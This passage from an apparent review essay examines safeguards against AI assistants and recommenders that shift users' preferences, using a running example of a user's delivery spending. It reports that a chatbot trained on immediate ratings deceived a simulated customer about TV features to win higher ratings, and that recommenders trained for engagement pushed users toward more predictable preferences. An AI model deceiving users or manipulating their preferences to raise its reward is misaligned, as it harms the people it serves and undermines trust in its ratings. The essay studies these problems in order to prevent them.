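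The wording of a question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often seen people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether it would make other people angry. Cunningham and colleagues add that people rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond, but this can correct only for differences the company has recorded, such as age, region and how much people use the app.

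Because so few people answer, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. If a prediction relies mainly on behaviour, Nora and Omar would get the same predicted answer because they behave alike, which is the problem the survey was meant to solve. To tell them apart, the assistant has to ask each of them.

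### Asking after the outcome

A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen, and an assistant can raise expectations without improving anything. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy with chatbots that advised simulated customers on what to buy. The chatbot could see each product's features and the customer couldn't. The researchers measured the true value of each purchase like this:

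- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1.
- Buying something suitable scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

A customer who paid £500 when a suitable television was available for £400 scored 0.8. As a chatbot was trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, its ratings rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, though none was.

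The researchers then trained a chatbot the same way, except that before giving a rating, the evaluator saw a language model's simulation of what happened after the purchase. Ratings and true value now rose together. Liang and colleagues argue that this can work even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic. They found similar results for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with real people, the method improved both satisfaction and the value of what people chose.

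This is the most encouraging evidence for delayed feedback, and unusually it includes price in the user's interest. An assistant could apply the idea by showing Nora the £104 at the end of the month before asking how well it had done. But the measure of true value assumes that the customer's requirements stay fixed, so it does not protect against an assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy, as Alice's did.

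Even a considered rating may partly reflect temptation. In the model from Anwar and colleagues, ratings and choices both mix enrichment and temptation, but the weight on enrichment, λ, is higher for ratings. In the earlier example of Nora's evening, free delivery had an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while the £6 delivery had an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. Nora would rate free delivery higher only if λ were above 0.6. At 0.5, the £6 delivery would score 6 and free delivery 5, so a survey would support the wrong option.

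### Cooling-off periods and reviews

Commitments protect a goal by letting people set a rule before they are tempted to break it. Nora's assistant could let her lower her delivery budget at once but make her wait until the next day to raise it. A one-day wait would keep her from raising the budget just because she was tired that evening, while still letting her change it soon if she had changed her mind. The phone limits in *Digital Addiction* had a similar delay and reduced phone use.

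The delay will sometimes stop her when she has a good reason to order, such as a sick child or a late train. The assistant could let her skip the delay for emergencies three times a month, but if she used those exceptions on ordinary tired evenings, her six paid deliveries would become nine. Stricter penalties aren't clearly better, since many savers in the Philippines who chose their own penalties ended up paying them.

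A periodic review asks the user to confirm or drop each goal. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests that a recommender could show people the preferences it has inferred and the past choices behind them. If it inferred that someone loved 1970s musicals and the person disagreed, it could treat those choices as an anomaly instead of a change in taste.

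The assistant could ask the user before moving any weight more than 0.1 from the figure the user last confirmed, and leave the weight unchanged until the user answers. In the worked example, Nora would get the question after five weeks. If her weights never moved that far, an occasional reminder would be enough. Fixed review dates work poorly because the weights can change too much between them. With 20 suggestions a week, the share rule updates the weights every five weeks, and thrift would have fallen to 0.10 by a review after three months and to 0.004 by one after six months.

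Nobody seems to have tested reviews like this, and people could easily approve them without reading, as they can with Claude Code's permission requests. The wording could also sway the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are identical. If a company tested several versions of the review and kept the one that led the most people to drop their thrift goals, the review would become another suggestion for them to accept.

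### Limiting the system's influence

These safeguards help an assistant track what its user endorses. Others are meant to limit how much the assistant changes the user.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating a recommender's influence before a company releases it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose, so that it can infer their preferences and predict how these will change.
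2. Use the model to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning preference changes the designer is willing to trust.

They try two versions of safe shifts. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The training objective then becomes:

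total score = engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by preferences under random recommendations

A system that changed people to enjoy what it offered would do well on their current preferences but badly on the other preferences. The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. They designed two directions to make users more predictable, so training a recommender for long-term engagement rewarded it for pushing users towards them.

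| Engagement judged by | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

With ordinary training, the recommender pulled users into one small region of the circle and showed them content that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised system's total was higher partly because it was trained to raise that total.

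In practice, a company would have to rely on the model's estimates because it can't see anyone's true preferences. When the researchers trained a penalised recommender entirely on estimated users, it still reached a true total of 15.52. The estimates overrated the ordinary system, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but they ranked the two systems correctly. Carroll and colleagues warn that real people's preferences are more complicated than those of their simulated users. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. If it assumed that people always choose what they want, Nora's £6 deliveries would count as a preference for spending.

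Kanwal and Tran turn the same idea into a fixed limit, which they call bounded influence. They compare the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

gap at time t = distance between (expected preferences under the system) and (expected preferences under the baseline)

The system must keep the sum of the gaps within a budget, B, and each gap below a maximum, δ. Suppose, for example, that Nora's endorsed weight on thrift would stay at 0.50 under the baseline, that B is 0.25, and that δ is 0.10.

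| Month | Endorsed weight with the assistant | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

In the fourth month, the assistant exceeds both limits. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so even a slow drift would eventually exceed it. The budget also penalises change that lasts. If Nora moved to 0.48 in the first month and stayed there, the total would pass 0.25 in the thirteenth month, however happy she was with the change. Because the formula compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to push her to 0.3 or to 0.7 would use none of the budget.

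Limits of this kind apply to user drift but don't protect against model drift. In the original worked example, Nora's endorsed weight stays at 0.5, so every gap is zero and the assistant would pass the test even while giving thrift a weight of 0.036.

### Who chooses the baseline?

Both methods depend on an assumption about how the user would have changed otherwise, and the choice of assumption can determine the result. Using Nora's initial preferences as the baseline makes every change suspect and leads towards reward lock-in. A baseline of random recommendations reflects whatever the shop sells, so it isn't neutral. If nine out of ten delivery slots cost money, a user who saw random slots might also come to think of paying as normal, and an assistant that had the same effect would look harmless.

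A baseline without the assistant has a different weakness. Kanwal and Tran accept that it suits a limit on manipulation but fails when people are already on a harmful path, as with addiction. Someone sliding into debt might need an assistant that changes them more than the limit allows. For education, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. By analogy, Nora's assistant could be compared with a friend who is good with money, though it would have to be shown to deserve that comparison. They leave the baseline and the limits open because choosing them requires judging which influences are acceptable. If the company makes those judgements alone, it sets the standard for measuring its own influence.

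Ashton and Franklin argue that no baseline can settle the matter without information about the user's meta-preferences. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People welcome some changes in their preferences and object to others.
2. Two people can undergo the same change for the same reason, and only one of them may welcome it.
3. Studying what caused the change therefore can't show whether it was acceptable.
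4. A system needs to know how each person wants their preferences to change.

A recipe app that got someone who dislikes mushrooms to like them would be helping if that person wished to like them, but interfering if they were happy to avoid them. People also care how a change comes about. Nora might be glad to become less anxious about money by reading about household budgets, but furious to learn that an assistant had reduced her anxiety by hiding prices.

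The argument is convincing against any system that relies on cause and effect alone, but it is less clear how an assistant would learn a user's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before a recommendation that would change someone, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. The assistant would then have to know how each suggestion will change Nora, which nobody can predict yet. It would be more practical to ask her at set-up which goals the assistant may try to change, and in which direction. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could manipulate a user's meta-preferences and then obtain sincere consent.

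Kanwal and Tran also use the term "meta-preference", but for constraints that the designer writes. These include bounded influence and a rule that people should endorse their path when they look back on it. They acknowledge that their list is not the only correct one. Who writes the constraints matters to Nora, because a limit on influence that a designer chose reflects the designer's view of how she should change rather than her own.

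### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional well-being mode that would combine several of these safeguards. The user would pick the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. As a coach, the assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could always overrule it. Nora's coach might point out that this would be her seventh paid delivery of the month, then book it if she insisted.

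The company would follow up days or weeks later to ask about regret and progress, with the user's permission. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to use long-term outcomes in training, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Reward features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering support without endorsing a bad plan.
- Train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
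- Compare whole conversations by what happened to people afterwards.

They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, see its reasons and can leave. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and suggest auditing those too. They also accept that follow-up answers would be noisy and sensitive, but point out that companies already train on engagement, which shapes people's lives without anyone checking the results. These replies are reasonable, but the like-count figures suggest a practical difficulty. If fewer than 1% of users turn on a setting, an opt-in mode may avoid paternalism mainly because it reaches so few people, and those who do turn it on may be the people who need it least.

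The choice of measure also matters. Anderson and colleagues mention established questionnaires, including one on satisfaction with life. But Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change in 2018, it found no difference in general well-being. One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". For thrift, that would mean tracking whether Nora kept to her £36 and asking whether she still wanted to, rather than measuring her satisfaction with life.

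### Methods that forget on purpose

Many engineers worry about the opposite problem, an assistant that keeps preferences its user has outgrown. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a method for forgetting old preferences quickly and selectively. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate, so the system should relearn the preferred length but keep the preference for accuracy.

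PEARL keeps a running average of how wrong its predictions about each user have been:

new average error = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

When a prediction error is larger than the user's average, PEARL becomes less certain about the features involved in that prediction and tries more alternatives, but stays confident about everything else. It was tested on 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, with simulated changes in some users' preferences. When the change was moderate, PEARL scored 4 points higher than always choosing the answer it expected the user to like best, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the expected favorite. A model that never updated did worse than choosing at random, which shows how much a stale record can hurt performance.

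The method reacts quickly. Suppose the average error for Nora is 0.1, and the assistant is 80% sure that she will wait for free delivery. She pays the £6, so the error is 0.8 and the average jumps to 0.59. This sensitivity is a poor fit for an endorsed goal, because a single lapse produces the same error as a real change of mind. However, PEARL first responds by exploring, which could bring back options the assistant had nearly stopped showing.

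An assistant could use one kind of method for everyday preferences and the other for declared goals. When it learns which recipes or delivery times Nora likes, it could quickly discount her older choices, since a mistake there does little harm and she can easily correct it. For her declared goals, a run of surprising choices could trigger the review question and leave the weight unchanged until she answers. The assistant would then keep an outdated goal only until the next review, and it wouldn't drop a goal she still held because of one bad week.

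### What the company gains or loses

A company might adopt safeguards voluntarily if they kept people using its product for longer, and there is some evidence that favoring quality can do this. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube reduced the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that held back low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a randomly chosen group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years.

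Companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after experiments lasting one or two weeks. In an experiment that short, YouTube's change would have looked like a mistake, and so might a spending limit that made Nora trust her assistant more in the long run. Longer experiments would help companies recognize safeguards that eventually benefit both them and their users.

These safeguards wouldn't help where the user's goal and the company's income really conflict. If Nora kept to £36 a month, whoever collects her delivery charges would lose £68 of the £104 she pays now, and would come out ahead only if she stayed longer or spent more elsewhere. A company that charged her a subscription for the assistant and took no share of her purchases would have much less reason to let her limit rise.
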